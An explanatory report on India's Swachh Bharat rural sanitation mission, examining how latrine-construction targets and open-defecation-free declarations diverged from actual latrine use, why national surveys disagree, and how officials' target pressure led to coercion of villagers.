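# Swachh Bharat's toilet targets and India's unused latrines: a case of target gaming

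## What did the Swachh Bharat Mission promise, and how was success counted?

The Swachh Bharat (Clean India) Mission is an Indian government sanitation programme that Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched on 2 October 2014. Its rural arm (hereafter "the Mission") was meant to end rural open defecation, which is defecating in fields and other open places instead of in a latrine, by 2 October 2019, the 150th anniversary of Mahatma Gandhi's birth. By that day every village, state and union territory had declared itself "open-defecation free" (ODF), according to the Swachh Bharat Mission's *FAQs- SBM Phase II*. Researchers who surveyed villages in those years found that open defecation had fallen greatly, but that many people still practised it, including some who had a latrine at home. Auditors found that some latrines were missing, defective or unused. The government disputes much of this evidence.

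Open defecation matters chiefly because it harms small children. Faeces left on the ground carry viruses, bacteria and parasite eggs into soil, water and food, and children swallow them. The Ministry of Drinking Water and Sanitation's *Guidelines for Swachh Bharat Mission Gramin* (2017) put the yearly toll of severe diarrhoea in developing countries at 1.5 million children and linked parasites to malnutrition and stunted growth. Families with latrines are also at risk, because they share wells and fields with neighbours who have none. Noronha and Dasgupta (2016), in *Monitoring Open Discharge Free India*, attribute the appeal of a village-wide target to this spillover, because partial coverage and partial use had brought disappointing health results.

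### Earlier programmes and the 2015 audit

India's first rural sanitation programme dates from 1954, long before the Swachh Bharat Mission, yet rural coverage was 1% in the 1981 census. The Total Sanitation Campaign, which began in 1999, relied on persuasion and a modest payment to households below the official poverty line. The cabinet raised that payment from Rs 2,200 to Rs 3,200, according to India Water Portal's *Upward revision of incentive amount for construction of individual household latrine*. The government told Parliament that the rate was still Rs 3,200 in 2011–12 and that households above the poverty line got nothing.

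Nirmal Bharat Abhiyan (another "Clean India" campaign) replaced it in April 2012 and put the cost of a latrine at Rs 10,000. The government told the Parliament of India that Rs 4,600 of this was a sanitation subsidy, up to Rs 4,500 came from the national rural jobs scheme, and the household paid Rs 900.

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of Total Sanitation Campaign/Nirmal Bharat Abhiyan* (2015) covers both programmes from 2009 to 2014. The auditors concluded that more than 30% of household latrines were defunct, based on 53 districts in eight states, where they counted 2.4 million defunct latrines among 7.19 million households (33%). The ministry's 2012 baseline survey had found a lower nationwide figure of 14.5 million defunct latrines out of 70.5 million (20.5%). Latrines were defunct because builders had done poor work or left them unfinished, and because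 owners had let them decay. In Uttar Pradesh, which had half the defunct latrines in the auditors' count, the recorded reason was that owners had not used or maintained them.

The auditors also compared the ministry's records with the census. By February 2011 the ministry had recorded 76.8 million latrines built in rural homes, while census-takers found only 51.5 million rural households with a latrine on the premises. In Sikkim, the ministry had recorded 94,600 latrines for 92,370 households. Ministry officials accepted the discrepancy and said that latrines had fallen out of use, that the two counts used different methods, and that states had probably over-reported to some extent to win more Nirmal Gram Puraskars, the government's prizes for villages free of open defecation. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that the ministry had no system for checking the data that districts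 submitted online.

The government had first promised latrines for all by 2012, then by 2017, then by 2022. Modi brought the date forward to 2019.

### The Mission's design

The Mission raised the existing toilet subsidy to a maximum of Rs 12,000 per eligible household, about $180 at the 2016 exchange rate. It stopped using money from the jobs scheme because combining the two budgets had caused delays. Households below the poverty line had priority. Above the line, the Ministry of Drinking Water and Sanitation limited the subsidy to certain groups, such as Scheduled Castes and Tribes, disabled people, landless labourers, small farmers and households headed by women. Everyone else had to build at their own expense. Officially, construction was secondary. The ministry described the Mission as "not about constructing toilets" and reserved 8% of central funds for campaigns and training.

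The Mission based its targets and funding on a baseline list of rural households without a latrine, and its task was to see that each of them got one. The list came from a ministry database. In 2012–13 the states had surveyed rural households and begun recording there which of them had a latrine. A household that a state had left off the database could not get a subsidy. States could revise the entries once a year, after villagers had brought claims and objections to the village assembly, but the ministry did not plan a new survey. Once a village had open-defecation-free (ODF) status, the community became responsible for keeping it, and any new household had to have access to a latrine.

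The mission tracked each latrine electronically. Local staff had until the 10th of every month to upload photographs of the previous month's latrines, and state officials had until the 15th to approve them. A phone app tagged each photograph with its location and had a field for recording use. The Ministry of Drinking Water and Sanitation also planned a dashboard to rank the states and promised further incentives to those that met their targets early. States could pay village motivators up to Rs 150 for every latrine built, or a sum for every village declared open defecation free (ODF).

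The yearly targets were numbers of latrines to build. The government reported to Parliament an "expected outcome" of 5 million latrines for 2014–15, 12 million for 2015–16 and 15 million for 2016–17, and construction exceeded these targets by 17%, 6% and 29%. Calling construction an outcome is odd, because the ministry's own guidelines class it as an output and latrine use as an outcome. NIRDPR, the government's institute for rural development, notes that the ministry repeatedly told states to focus on outcomes and not too much on outputs.

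### What ODF meant, and how a village obtained it

The Mission aimed to make India open defecation free (ODF), but for its first eight months, until 9 June 2015, every city, village and state had its own understanding of the term, according to the television network NDTV. The ministry then sent the states a definition and said that the lack of one had caused many problems, according to Business Standard's *Uniform definition given to Open Defecation Free*. Noronha and Dasgupta trace the term to Bangladesh between 2000 and 2003, where campaigners wanted villages to keep faeces out of the environment and did not think building latrines was enough.

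The Indian definition keeps that emphasis. ODF is "the termination of faecal-oral transmission", the passage of germs from one person's faeces to another person's mouth. Two conditions define it:

- nobody can see faeces in the village or its surroundings;
- every household, and every public or community institution, uses a safe technology to dispose of faeces.

A latrine meets the second condition if it has two enclosed pits, where waste can decompose before anyone handles it, but not if it empties into an open drain.

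The ministry's model checklist turns the definition into nine points, and a village must pass them all. Four concern households: access to a latrine, use by every member, protection against flies and safe disposal. The other five concern visible faeces and the latrines of schools and village childcare centres. A household fails if even one member sometimes defecates in the fields, but it can pass without owning a latrine, because a shared or public one counts as access. The checklist also includes questions on soap and handwashing, but the answers do not affect the result.

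The Ministry of Drinking Water and Sanitation set out the procedure as follows:

1. The village's vigilance committee confirms that open defecation has stopped, and the village assembly passes a resolution declaring the village ODF.
2. Within three months the state verifies the claim, through its own team or an outside agency. At least one round of verification must reach every household.
3. About six months later comes a second verification, to see whether the change has lasted.
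4. The central ministry rechecks a small percentage of the villages.

These steps were "indicative only". Sanitation is a state responsibility under India's constitution, so each state could design its own procedure, and the ministry's advice to make surprise visits at dawn and dusk was not binding. A village could also be declared ODF before it was inspected, because the ministry held that "verification may not be considered a pre-condition to declaration". According to *Swachh Bharat Mission* (2021), a budget brief from the Delhi research group Accountability Initiative, 309,709 villages had been declared ODF by 15 January 2018, and 64% of them had been verified. The other 36%, some 110,000 villages, had been declared ODF but not verified. In a letter of August 2017, the ministry added that a verified village would not necessarily lose its status over a temporary "slip-back", though the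 district would then have to close the gap.

Districts faced a stricter test. Before a district went into the database as ODF, its state had to ensure full coverage and verification of the declared villages, repair of dysfunctional latrines, and location-tagged photographs. But the declaration form is a single sentence in which the district's chief administrator states that "my district is open defecation free". It has blanks for the name and date but no space for evidence. NDTV describes declarations passing from village to district to state once builders had supplied the latrines "as per the baseline demand".

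### From purpose to paperwork

Several measures lie between healthier children and that signed form. Each measure in the table is easier to record than the one above it and can be met even when the one above it is not met.

| Measure | What would establish it | How it can part from the measure above |
|---|---|---|
| Child health | Records of illness, growth and deaths | |
| No open defecation | Observation, and questions to everyone in the village | Children catch the same infections from other sources |
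| Use | Questions to each member of a household with a latrine | People without a latrine still go to the fields |
| Ownership | A visit to every house | The owners leave the latrine idle |
| Latrines built for listed households | A photograph and a database entry | Households off the list have none |
| Declaration filed | A resolution or a signed form | The signatory declares more than builders have finished |

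A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. Every measure below child health is a proxy for it, and the ministry could hardly have managed without proxies, because nobody can watch for open defecation in 600,000 villages. But when rewards and rankings depend on a proxy, officials can raise it without advancing the goal. Target gaming is meeting a target in a way that does not serve the target's purpose. A state that reports latrines nobody built, in order to win village prizes, is gaming its target. An unused latrine is weaker evidence of gaming, since the official who paid for it may have acted in good faith.

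The link at the top of the table is also uncertain. In a randomised trial across 80 villages in Madhya Pradesh, the Total Sanitation Campaign modestly increased the number of latrines and slightly reduced open defecation, but children's health did not improve. The change in behaviour was too small to show much about what ending open defecation entirely would do.

The Ministry of Drinking Water and Sanitation recognised that it needed to monitor toilet use. But it proposed to measure "toilet usage as reflected in creation of ODF communities", so declaring a community open defecation free (ODF) would count as evidence of the toilet use that the declaration was supposed to certify. Independent agencies were to run a separate yearly survey as a check.

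Coverage, the share of households officially recorded as having a latrine, can mislead even when every official is honest. Take an imaginary village of 100 households. Surveyors in 2012–13 registered 90 of them: 30 with a latrine and 60 without, and those 60 form the baseline list. The other ten are absent from the register. The surveyors overlooked four, and six came into being later, when married sons set up homes of their own. Recorded coverage is then:

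(households registered with a latrine + latrines built for listed households) ÷ registered households

Recorded coverage starts at 30/90, or 33%. Once all 60 listed households have latrines, it reaches 90/90, and the village has "100% coverage". But only 90 of the 100 households actually have a latrine, and if six of the 30 older latrines have collapsed, only 84 have one that works. Recorded coverage would still reach 100% if the register had missed forty households. The state could add the missing ten at the annual revision, but that would have cut the village's recorded coverage to 90% and left ten more latrines to build before the deadline. None of these numbers would change if half the village kept defecating in the open.

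### The official totals

The official series starts at 39% coverage in October 2014, although the government told the Parliament of India that coverage was 42% on that date and 62% in March 2017. On 1 July 2019 coverage stood at 98%, and 30 states and union territories had declared themselves open defecation free. Bihar, Odisha, West Bengal, Telangana and Goa had not, according to Accountability Initiative's *Swachh Bharat Mission* (2019). These five made the declaration within the next three months.

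The Press Information Bureau's *Swachh Bharat Mission Grameen* claims that the mission reached 100% coverage in five years, with more than 100 million latrines and over 600,000 open-defecation-free (ODF) villages. A later state-by-state tally totals 109,045,923 latrines, 22.2 million of them in Uttar Pradesh. The government regards ODF as achieved, and the Bureau describes the challenge now as sustaining use. The government still offers Rs 12,000 to new eligible households that need a latrine.

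## How much open defecation remained, and why do the surveys disagree?

In late 2018, when official toilet coverage was close to 100%, about 44% of rural people in four north Indian states still defecated in the open. This estimate comes from the Research Institute for Compassionate Economics (RICE), a non-profit that had surveyed villages there in 2013–14 and returned between September and December 2018. The government's sanitation survey of that winter found only about 10% for all of rural India. The two surveys covered different areas and worded their questions differently, which explains much of the gap but probably not all of it.

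### The RICE estimates

*Changes in Open Defecation in Rural North India* (Gupta, Khalid and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,558 households with 9,812 members in 120 villages of Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh. (The text says 157 villages, but the state counts add up to 120.) Surveyors looked for 1,389 households from the earlier survey, interviewed 1,224 of them and added 334 others. Before asking where each household member usually defecated, they remarked that some people use a latrine and some like to go in the open, so that neither answer would seem shameful.

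| | Open defecation, 2014 | Open defecation, 2018 | Households with a latrine, 2014 | Households with a latrine, 2018 | Open defecation among people with a latrine at home, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar | 75% | 60% | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 68% | 25% | 43% | 90% | 16% |
| Rajasthan | 76% | 53% | 31% | 78% | 40% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 65% | 39% | 42% | 73% | 21% |
| All four | 70% | 44% | 37% | 71% | 23% |

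The fall of 26 points in about four years was faster than the decline between 2005 and 2015, when the National Family Health Survey, a large government household survey, recorded a drop of less than two points a year in these states. But RICE's results were still far from the official figures. In December 2018 the government told Parliament that latrine coverage was 100% in three of the states and 91% in Bihar, where RICE found a latrine in only half the households.

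The four states do not represent India. They hold over two-fifths of its rural population, and open defecation was more common there than elsewhere.

The estimate also depends on how researchers weight the sample. Without weights, it is 42%. Weighting people by age and sex to match the 2011 census gives 44%, the figure that Gupta and colleagues prefer. Also weighting them by schooling and household possessions, to match the National Family Health Survey of 2015–16, gives 57%, because the RICE households owned more than those in that survey. The researchers think they probably visited too many better-off homes, in which case the true figure was above 44%.

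### Where the fall came from

In both 2014 and 2018, 23% of people with a latrine at home defecated in the open. A Kitagawa decomposition, a standard tool in demography, splits the change in the overall open defecation rate into a part due to changes in the share of people with a latrine at home and a part due to changes in behaviour among people with and without one.

The published figures do not include the rate among non-owners, but simple arithmetic supplies it:

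- 2014: (37% × 23%) + (63% × non-owners' rate) = 70%, so the non-owners' rate was 97.6%
- 2018: (71% × 23%) + (29% × non-owners' rate) = 44%, so the non-owners' rate was 95.4%

The behaviour part is the fall in each group's rate, multiplied by that group's average share of the population over the two years. Owners averaged 54% of the population and non-owners 46%:

(0 points × 54%) + (2.2 points × 46%) = about 1 point

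The 34-point rise in latrine ownership accounts for the other 25 points of the 26-point fall in open defecation. That figure is the rise multiplied by the average gap between the two groups' rates, 73.5 points. Latrine owners were no more likely to use their latrines than before.

In Madhya Pradesh, changes in behaviour accounted for 7 of the 43 percentage points by which open defecation fell. In Rajasthan, new latrines alone would have cut open defecation by 30 points, but both owners and non-owners became more likely to defecate in the open, which offset 7 points of that reduction.

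The decomposition does not identify causes. If someone got a latrine in 2016 and stopped defecating in the open, the method attributes that change in behaviour to ownership. The owners of 2018 were also a different group from the owners of 2014, many of whom had wanted a latrine enough to build one before the Mission began. With so many newer and perhaps less willing owners, one might have expected the 23% to rise. It stayed level, which may mean that the Mission persuaded some people to change their behaviour.

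Latrine owners were as likely to defecate in the open in 2018 as in 2014, but there were more of them. Owners who went outside made up about 9% of the population in 2014 and 16% in 2018. Their share of everyone who defecated in the open rose from roughly one in eight to more than one in three, and building more latrines would not change their behaviour.

The same researchers had projected in 2014 that over 40% of people in these states would defecate in the open even if every household had a latrine. Gupta and colleagues consider the new data consistent with that projection, but the comparison is weak because 29% of households still had no latrine. In Madhya Pradesh, which came closest to full ownership, 25% of people defecated in the open.

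### What the official surveys found

The government's main evidence is the National Annual Rural Sanitation Survey (NARSS), which the ministry commissioned and the World Bank backed. *Is Rural India Open Defecation Free?* (Kudrati, 2019) reports that the 2018–19 round found that 93.1% of rural households had access to a latrine. That round put open defecation at about 10%, according to a Reuters report on the news site Onmanorama in May 2019.

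Two other government surveys give less favourable results. In the 76th round of the statistics ministry's National Sample Survey, 71.1% of rural households had access to a latrine. In the National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 27% of rural households across India and 34% in RICE's four states reported open defecation (Vyas and Gupta, 2023, *Is open defecation still prevalent in rural north India?*).

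| Survey | Dates | Sample | What surveyors asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Sample Survey, 76th round | July–December 2018 | 63,786 rural households, all India | Does the household have access to a latrine? | 71.1% with access |
| RICE | September–December 2018 | 1,558 households, four states | Where does each member usually defecate? | 44% of people in the open |
| NARSS 2018–19 | October 2018–February 2019 | 92,040 rural households, all India | Access and use | 93.1% with access, about 10% in the open |
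| National Family Health Survey | 2019–21 | Rural households, all India | What kind of toilet do members usually use? | 27% of households in the open |

The first and third surveys overlapped in time, yet they differ by 22 percentage points on the share of households with access to a latrine. In Uttar Pradesh, the National Sample Survey found that 52% of rural households had access when official coverage was 100%. RICE found latrines in 73% of the households it surveyed there, which is closer to the official figure than the government's own survey result.

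The widely quoted figure of 93.4% "rural toilet usage", which the ministry cited from NARSS in January 2019, comes from the survey's 2017–18 round. Hathi and Srivastav, two RICE researchers, report that it describes only people in households with access to a latrine, which were 77% of the total. Multiplying the two percentages puts regular latrine use at about 72% of rural people. The remaining 28% either had no access or did not use the latrine regularly.

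### Asking about each person

The National Family Health Survey asks one question about latrine use for the whole household. If a woman uses the latrine and her father-in-law defecates in the fields, she may well answer "latrine". RICE found that in 40% of households with a latrine, at least one member defecated in the open.

Vyas, Srivastav and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring open defecation in India using survey questions*, tested how much the wording of the question matters. Between March and July 2018, their surveyors visited 2,431 rural households in Bihar, Gujarat, Karnataka and Odisha, about 94% of which had a latrine. The researchers randomly assigned each household one of two questionnaires, and the surveyors did not know which until they began the interview. In 1,216 households they asked the National Family Health Survey's question. In the other 1,215 they said that some people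 defecate in the open and some use the latrine, before asking where each member aged five or over had last defecated.

Asking about each person found 20 to 21 percentage points more open defecation than asking about the household as a whole (95% confidence interval 16 to 25). Among households that had received help to build their latrine, mostly from the government, the difference was 28 to 29 points. The household question therefore undercounts open defecation most among the households where the Mission did most of its work.

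The two questionnaires differed in three ways: whether surveyors asked about individuals, whether they asked about the last time or the usual habit, and whether they made the opening remark. Because all three changed together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. No one checked the answers against behaviour either. An earlier study by Sinha and colleagues, which used sensors in latrines, found only poor to moderate agreement between what people said and what they did. But most people will think that using the latrine is the respectable answer, so the question that leads more people to admit to open defecation is probably more accurate.

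The result does much to reconcile RICE's findings with those of the National Family Health Survey. Vyas and Gupta calculate that in the four states only 2% of households with access to a latrine reported open defecation in 2019–21, against RICE's 23% of people in such households. The 21-point difference is almost exactly the effect of the wording. The family health survey had also added follow-up questions asking anyone who answered "open defecation" whether the household had access to a latrine, which may have prompted some people to change their answer.

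Vyas and Gupta add 10 to 20 points to the survey's results to correct for wording, which gives 37–47% for rural India and 44–54% for the four states. Twenty points is too much, because the experiment covered households with latrines and the wording can hardly affect those without one. Since 75% of rural households had access to a latrine, a correction of about 15 points seems more reasonable, which gives roughly 42% for rural India. This estimate is still rough because the households in the experiment did not represent the country.

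Their second method predicts each person's behaviour from age, sex, state, latrine type and possessions, and gives 45% for the four states. But the link between these traits and behaviour comes from RICE's 2018 data, so the estimate depends on the assumption, which this method cannot test, that people with a given kind of latrine behaved as they had in 2018.

### The dispute over RICE and NARSS

The ministry rejected the RICE study as grossly misleading. NDTV's *Swachh Bharat Mission Well On Track To Achieve ODF India* lists the ministry's objections. The sample was tiny compared with the nearly 50 million households in the four states, and it came from only 11 districts. The paper said "late 2018" without exact dates, although latrine building was moving fast. New households made up 21% of the sample. RICE had asked whether households owned a latrine, but some people share one or use a public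 one.

Sangita Vyas, who co-wrote the study, replied in The Hindu's *Coercion used for toilet construction* (2019) that every sample survey has sampling error, which researchers can quantify, and that the government regularly cites sample surveys itself. She is right about the number of households, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. The ministry accepts this when it defends NARSS's estimate for all of Haryana, which is based on 1,530 households in 102 villages, as representative.

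The objection about districts is stronger. In Madhya Pradesh, where RICE visited three of 52 districts, it found latrines in 90% of households, while the National Family Health Survey later found access in only 69%. So RICE's figures for single states are shaky. The two surveys agree much better for the four states together, at 71% and 67%.

The other objections matter less. Building continued in Bihar after the survey, so the results there soon went out of date, but Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh had already declared themselves ODF and had largely finished building. New households would distort the trend only if they differed from those they joined or replaced. Asking about ownership understates access, but it does not affect the 44%, because surveyors asked separately where each person defecated. Someone who used a neighbour's latrine would have been counted as using one.

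NARSS faced more serious allegations. In the Reuters report, Payal Hathi and Nikhil Srivastav said they had attended survey design meetings where government representatives told the contractor, Kantar Public, that the goal was to report low open defecation. Hathi also said the questionnaire contained leading questions and the government had ignored suggestions for fixing them. Seven surveyors gave estimates for their states far above the published ones, and two called the findings "impossible". One, in Rajasthan, said surveyors marked villages as ODF even after seeing faeces or people defecating outside. Kantar did not respond to requests for comment. The World Bank said it had received no formal complaint about the surveyors' work and that a survey of this size would have inconsistencies. By then it had paid India $417.4 million in funds linked to NARSS.

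Reuters also visited Shikrawa in Haryana, a state where NARSS had found 0.3% of rural people defecating in the open. Interviews with 27 people there suggested that at least 330 villagers did so.

The Ministry of Drinking Water and Sanitation denied all of it. Its *Official response from MDWS to recent Reuters story* states that an expert group, including the World Bank and UNICEF, approved the methods and oversaw the fieldwork, and that RICE staff attended a few meetings for the 2017–18 round and none for 2018–19. According to the ministry, surveyors did not know whether a village had ODF status, the software recorded the length of every interview, and analysts at the centre, not surveyors, decided whether a village passed. The ministry also said that surveyors who had each seen a few villages could not estimate open defecation for a whole state.

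That last point is fair, and one village in Haryana cannot refute a state average. But the reply does not directly address what Hathi and Srivastav said they heard at the meetings they did attend. Interview times and central analysis also don't protect against leading questions. The allegations remain unproven. The stronger reason to doubt NARSS is that the National Sample Survey, also a government survey, found access 22 percentage points lower in the same months.

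### Two reasons to give a false answer

The Ministry of Drinking Water and Sanitation and RICE's researchers both argue that villagers misled surveyors, but they disagree about what villagers hid. The ministry says households conceal a latrine in the hope of another subsidy. The National Statistical Office gives the same warning about its own 71.1% figure, because its surveyors asked about government benefits just before asking about latrines. RICE's researchers argue that people conceal open defecation because they fear punishment. More than half the households in their survey knew of some coercion in their village.

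Both motives are plausible, but nobody has measured either. For hidden latrines to explain the whole gap between the National Sample Survey and NARSS, nearly a quarter of households with access would have had to deny having it. That seems high, and the National Family Health Survey, conducted over the next three years, still found that only 75% of rural households had access.

The subsidy motive also cannot explain the 23%, because those people lived in households that had told the surveyor about their latrine. They alone make up 16% of the population of the four states, and the true share would be higher if fear of punishment kept some people from admitting to open defecation.

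Surveyors can avoid the first problem by looking for the latrine. Novotný, Borde and colleagues (2024), in *The process, outcomes and context of the sanitation change*, did this in 20 clusters of homes in Ranchi district, Jharkhand. They surveyed 499 households in 2016 and 871 in late 2019, just after the Mission ended, though not the same households each time. Official coverage there rose from 7% to 100%, while the surveyed share of households with a working latrine rose from 15% to 88% (85% in the paper's abstract). The final official figure was therefore too high, but most of the latrines existed and worked.

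Latrine use also improved, unlike in the RICE survey. Among households with a working latrine, the share reporting that they used it consistently rose from 54% to 85%. The share of households practising open defecation in at least some seasons fell from 93% to 26%. By the Kitagawa method, more consistent use accounts for roughly 16 percentage points of that fall, compared with 1 point in the RICE states. These figures rely on self-reported use. The researchers also chose the area partly because a local charity could help them there, and they think it did better than most of rural Jharkhand because it is close to the state capital. Even so, the results show that rates of use did not have to stagnate.

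These figures largely leave out small children, because RICE counted only people over two and the wording experiment counted only people aged five or over. In the Jharkhand villages, 69% of families with a child under five and a latrine from the Mission did not report putting the child's faeces in it, and most families threw them away in the open. A village where this happens does not meet the official definition of ODF, even if all its adults use latrines.

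### Since 2019

The newest national survey, the sixth National Family Health Survey, has not settled the matter. The government released its fact sheets on 29 May 2026, according to Chatterjee (2026) in *India's Child Health*, but they contain no sanitation figures. Health ministry officials told The New Indian Express that other surveys already track sanitation and that including it would be duplication (*Key indicators cited as 'missing' in NHFS-6 being monitored through databases*, 2026). The Pioneer's *NFHS-6 indicators not omitted* (2026) reports that Mallikarjun Kharge, president of the opposition Congress party, accused the government of hiding data that exposed its failures. A fuller national report is due, but officials have not promised that it will cover latrines.

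The census may help more, but its latrine figures have yet to appear. Between April and September 2026, enumerators listed every house and asked 33 questions, some about household facilities, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 Phase 1 completed in 23 States and UTs* (2026). The population count is due to end in March 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Census 2027* (2026).

The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimate that the number of people defecating in the open in India fell by more than 676 million between 2000 and 2024, according to NDTV. Worldwide, UNICEF estimates that the number fell from 784 million in 2015 to 354 million in 2024. Both figures include towns, and the Indian one begins 14 years before the Mission, so they are weak evidence of what the Mission achieved in villages. The latest direct national measurement, from 2019–21, put open defecation at 27% of rural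 households, which is probably too low.

It is uncertain whether people have since returned to open defecation, because none of these surveys revisited the same households after 2019. There are reasons to expect some reversal. In 2017 the research group Accountability Initiative surveyed villages in Udaipur, Rajasthan, that already had ODF status. Only 45% of people used their latrine where pressure from village officials was the main reason for building it, compared with about 80% where the reason was convenience or a lack of open space. In Jharkhand, 31% of households said in 2019 that they would pay nothing for a latrine like the Mission's, and Novotný and colleagues doubt that such owners will pay to repair their latrines or empty the pits.

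## How were villages declared open-defecation free, and what did checks find?

Many village officials in north India filed for open-defecation free (ODF) status once builders had finished most of the latrines on the baseline list, and rarely considered whether people used them. Auditors who visited villages declared ODF found families without a latrine, latrines that did not work, and latrines that existed only in the records.

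The fullest account of how officials made these declarations comes from 156 interviews with village and block officials (blocks are the tier of government between village and district). Two of the RICE researchers conducted the interviews between August and December 2018, in the same villages as the household survey, and published the results in The India Forum, an online magazine. They found the officials by asking residents to name people who had worked on the Mission, so the sample was not random, and they did not publish how many officials gave each answer. But the officials were mostly describing their own conduct and had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

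### Pressure from above

A block coordinator in Madhya Pradesh had to get 18,000 latrines built by 2 October 2018. He said he and his colleagues had "put motivation aside" to concentrate on construction. He was on a temporary contract, and his superiors had threatened to dismiss him unless he got 700 latrines built. He had so little time that his wife entered the data for him.

Other officials in the state described similar threats. A village secretary said the head of the district administration had warned secretaries that their jobs were in danger and elected village heads that they could lose office. Health and childcare workers had to join dawn patrols to stop people defecating in the fields, and those who objected sometimes lost their pay until they complied. The government had described the vigilance committees that ran these patrols as "affirmative community action". In Udaipur district,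 Rajasthan, officials declared 30 village councils ODF in 30 days, according to Gupta and colleagues.

The pressure did produce latrines. In RICE's 2014 survey, under 10% of households had received government help to build one. By 2018, 39% had received help within the previous five years. Senior officials also visited villages far more often than under earlier programmes, sometimes at six in the morning. Most local officials understood the latrine design the ministry recommended.

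### What officials took ODF to mean

Many officials told the researchers that the Mission was meant to end open defecation, but quickly added that the real pressure on them was to build latrines. Many had instructions to declare a village ODF once the households eligible for a subsidy had latrines, which in many places meant the households on the baseline list. Some said their superiors had told them to file the paperwork when only 70% or 80% of the listed households had one.

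In the imaginary village of 100 households described earlier, the list named 60 without a latrine. An official who filed at 70% completion would do so once builders had finished 42 latrines. With the 30 older latrines, 72 households would then have one. If 23% of the people in those households still defecated in the open, as in RICE's survey, only about 55% of villagers would be using a latrine at home when the village was declared ODF, even if every reported latrine existed.

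One official in Uttar Pradesh said that a village with 390 latrines out of a target of 400 was already open-defecation free, even if 70% of people did not use them, because "it is what is on paper that matters."

The records of the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) suggest a similar threshold. CAG's *Rural Sanitation* (2017) covers villages along the Ganges, where a river clean-up programme paid for latrines under the Mission's rules. In Uttar Pradesh, the auditors checked 19 village councils that had ODF status on 31 March 2017. Together, these councils had built 5,437 of the 6,824 latrines they needed, or 80%. Some may have finished while others were much further behind.

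In Bihar, one village head used "to become ODF" to mean receiving the subsidy. The state at first withheld payment until every household in a ward had built a latrine. It then lowered the requirement in steps to 50% before dropping it in 2018. Several officials thought the rule had slowed construction.

### Coercion

RICE's survey asked households about three kinds of coercion.

| Kind of coercion | Own household experienced it | Knew of it in the village |
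|---|---|---|
| Someone stopped or harassed people defecating in the open | 9% | 47% |
| Officials withheld benefits or threatened to | 5% | 25% |
| Officials imposed fines or threatened to | 2% | 26% |
| Any of the three | 12% | 56% |

The 12% is a better guide than the 56% to how many households faced coercion directly, because a whole village may hear of one threat. The share of households facing it directly was highest in Rajasthan (19%) and Madhya Pradesh (17%).

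In Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh, officials often carried out their threats. A ration dealer in Rajasthan said that a senior official had asked dealers to refuse subsidised food to families whose ration cards lacked a stamp for a clean home. They did so for two or three months, until everyone had built a latrine. In Madhya Pradesh, a revenue official ordered a subordinate to cancel farmers' credit cards and refuse land records and caste certificates to people who would not build. Officials in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar more often described threats that nobody expected them to carry out.

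Coercion fell most heavily on Dalits, whose castes others have treated as untouchable, and on Adivasis, India's tribal peoples. Among households with a latrine, Dalits were more than twice as likely as other groups to report coercion, and Adivasis almost three times as likely. The difference was just as large within villages and remained when Gupta and colleagues looked only at households without a latrine in 2014. An elected village head in Madhya Pradesh said police had picked up residents of two Dalit wards, who then agreed to build latrines.

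Villages where more people reported coercion also had more latrines and less open defecation. This does not prove that coercion worked, since officials who threatened people may also have done more to help them build. Accountability Initiative's survey of 565 households in areas of Udaipur with ODF status, conducted between April and June 2017, gives a reason to doubt that any effect would last. Where households built latrines mainly under official pressure, only 45% of people used them, far fewer than where owners had their own reasons to build. People who built under pressure probably wanted a latrine less to begin with, so the gap does not measure the effect of coercion. It does show that a latrine built under pressure was weak evidence of use.

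### Why people left latrines unused

In rural India, emptying latrine pits has long fallen to people from castes treated as untouchable. People from other castes regard the work as degrading and refuse to empty their own pits, and the stigma makes it hard to hire anyone else.

Many owners also expect a small pit to fill sooner than it does. RICE asked how long a pit three feet wide, long and deep would last a family of five, and 40% of households gave too short a time. Open defecation was much less common among owners with large pits, especially in Hindu households. Large pits cost more, so wealth may explain part of this pattern. But Hindu latrine owners were more likely than Muslim owners to defecate in the open whatever the size of the pit, as one would expect if caste ideas mattered.

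The ministry's solution was the twin-pit latrine. A family fills one pit, then uses the other while the waste in the first decomposes, which takes six months to a year. Only 25% of latrines in the RICE survey had twin pits, but the share was 42% among those built with government support. In Uttar Pradesh, where many officials said households needed twin pits to get the subsidy, it was 61%. But 48% of owners with twin pits defeated the purpose by using both at once, for example by joining them with a pipe to make one large pit. When RICE asked why the government recommended twin pits, about 45% of households thought the aim was a bigger pit.

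People wanted latrines that cost far more than the government offered. Households that built their own spent about Rs 34,000 on average, nearly three times the maximum subsidy of Rs 12,000. Households usually received the money only after building, and many could not afford to wait. Local officials therefore hired contractors, who built about half of the latrines that the Mission supported in Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh. A village watchman in Madhya Pradesh said that people used a contractor when they only wanted to "check the box".

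People with a contractor-built household latrine were almost 10 percentage points more likely to defecate in the open than people whose households had received money to build their own. Poor workmanship may not explain all of this difference. Adivasi households, which are poorer on average, were more likely to get a contractor-built latrine, and families who built their own may have wanted a latrine more. The contractors' work was better than under earlier programmes.

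Contractor involvement and low spending cannot fully explain why people don't use their latrines. In Rajasthan, contractors had built latrines for only 2% of households, and households spent an average of Rs 51,000 per latrine. Yet 40% of people with a latrine at home defecated in the open, the highest rate of the four states.

Water supply may partly explain why some people with latrines still defecate in the open. Exum, Gorin and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the declarations of open defecation free status under the Swachh Bharat*, analysed 11,549 households in Rajasthan that had access to a latrine. The odds that someone in the household regularly defecated in the open were 1.9 times as high where the drinking water supply was unpredictable as where it was reliable, and 1.8 times as high where fetching water took more than half an hour as where nobody had to fetch it. These estimates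 adjust for wealth, household size and several other differences. Households with ventilated pit latrines, which need no water for flushing, had lower odds than those with pour-flush latrines.

But many people manage without a water supply at the latrine. In Uttarakhand, auditors found that 253 of the 400 household latrines they inspected had no water facilities. Only 27 households said that they did not fully use their latrines, which the auditors blamed on "misconceptions". Some people may have been reluctant to admit underuse to an auditor.

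### False records and broken latrines

A village declared open-defecation free could fall short of that standard because officials had recorded latrines that did not exist, because latrines did not work, because people did not use working ones, or because the baseline list omitted households. Only the first necessarily involves a false record.

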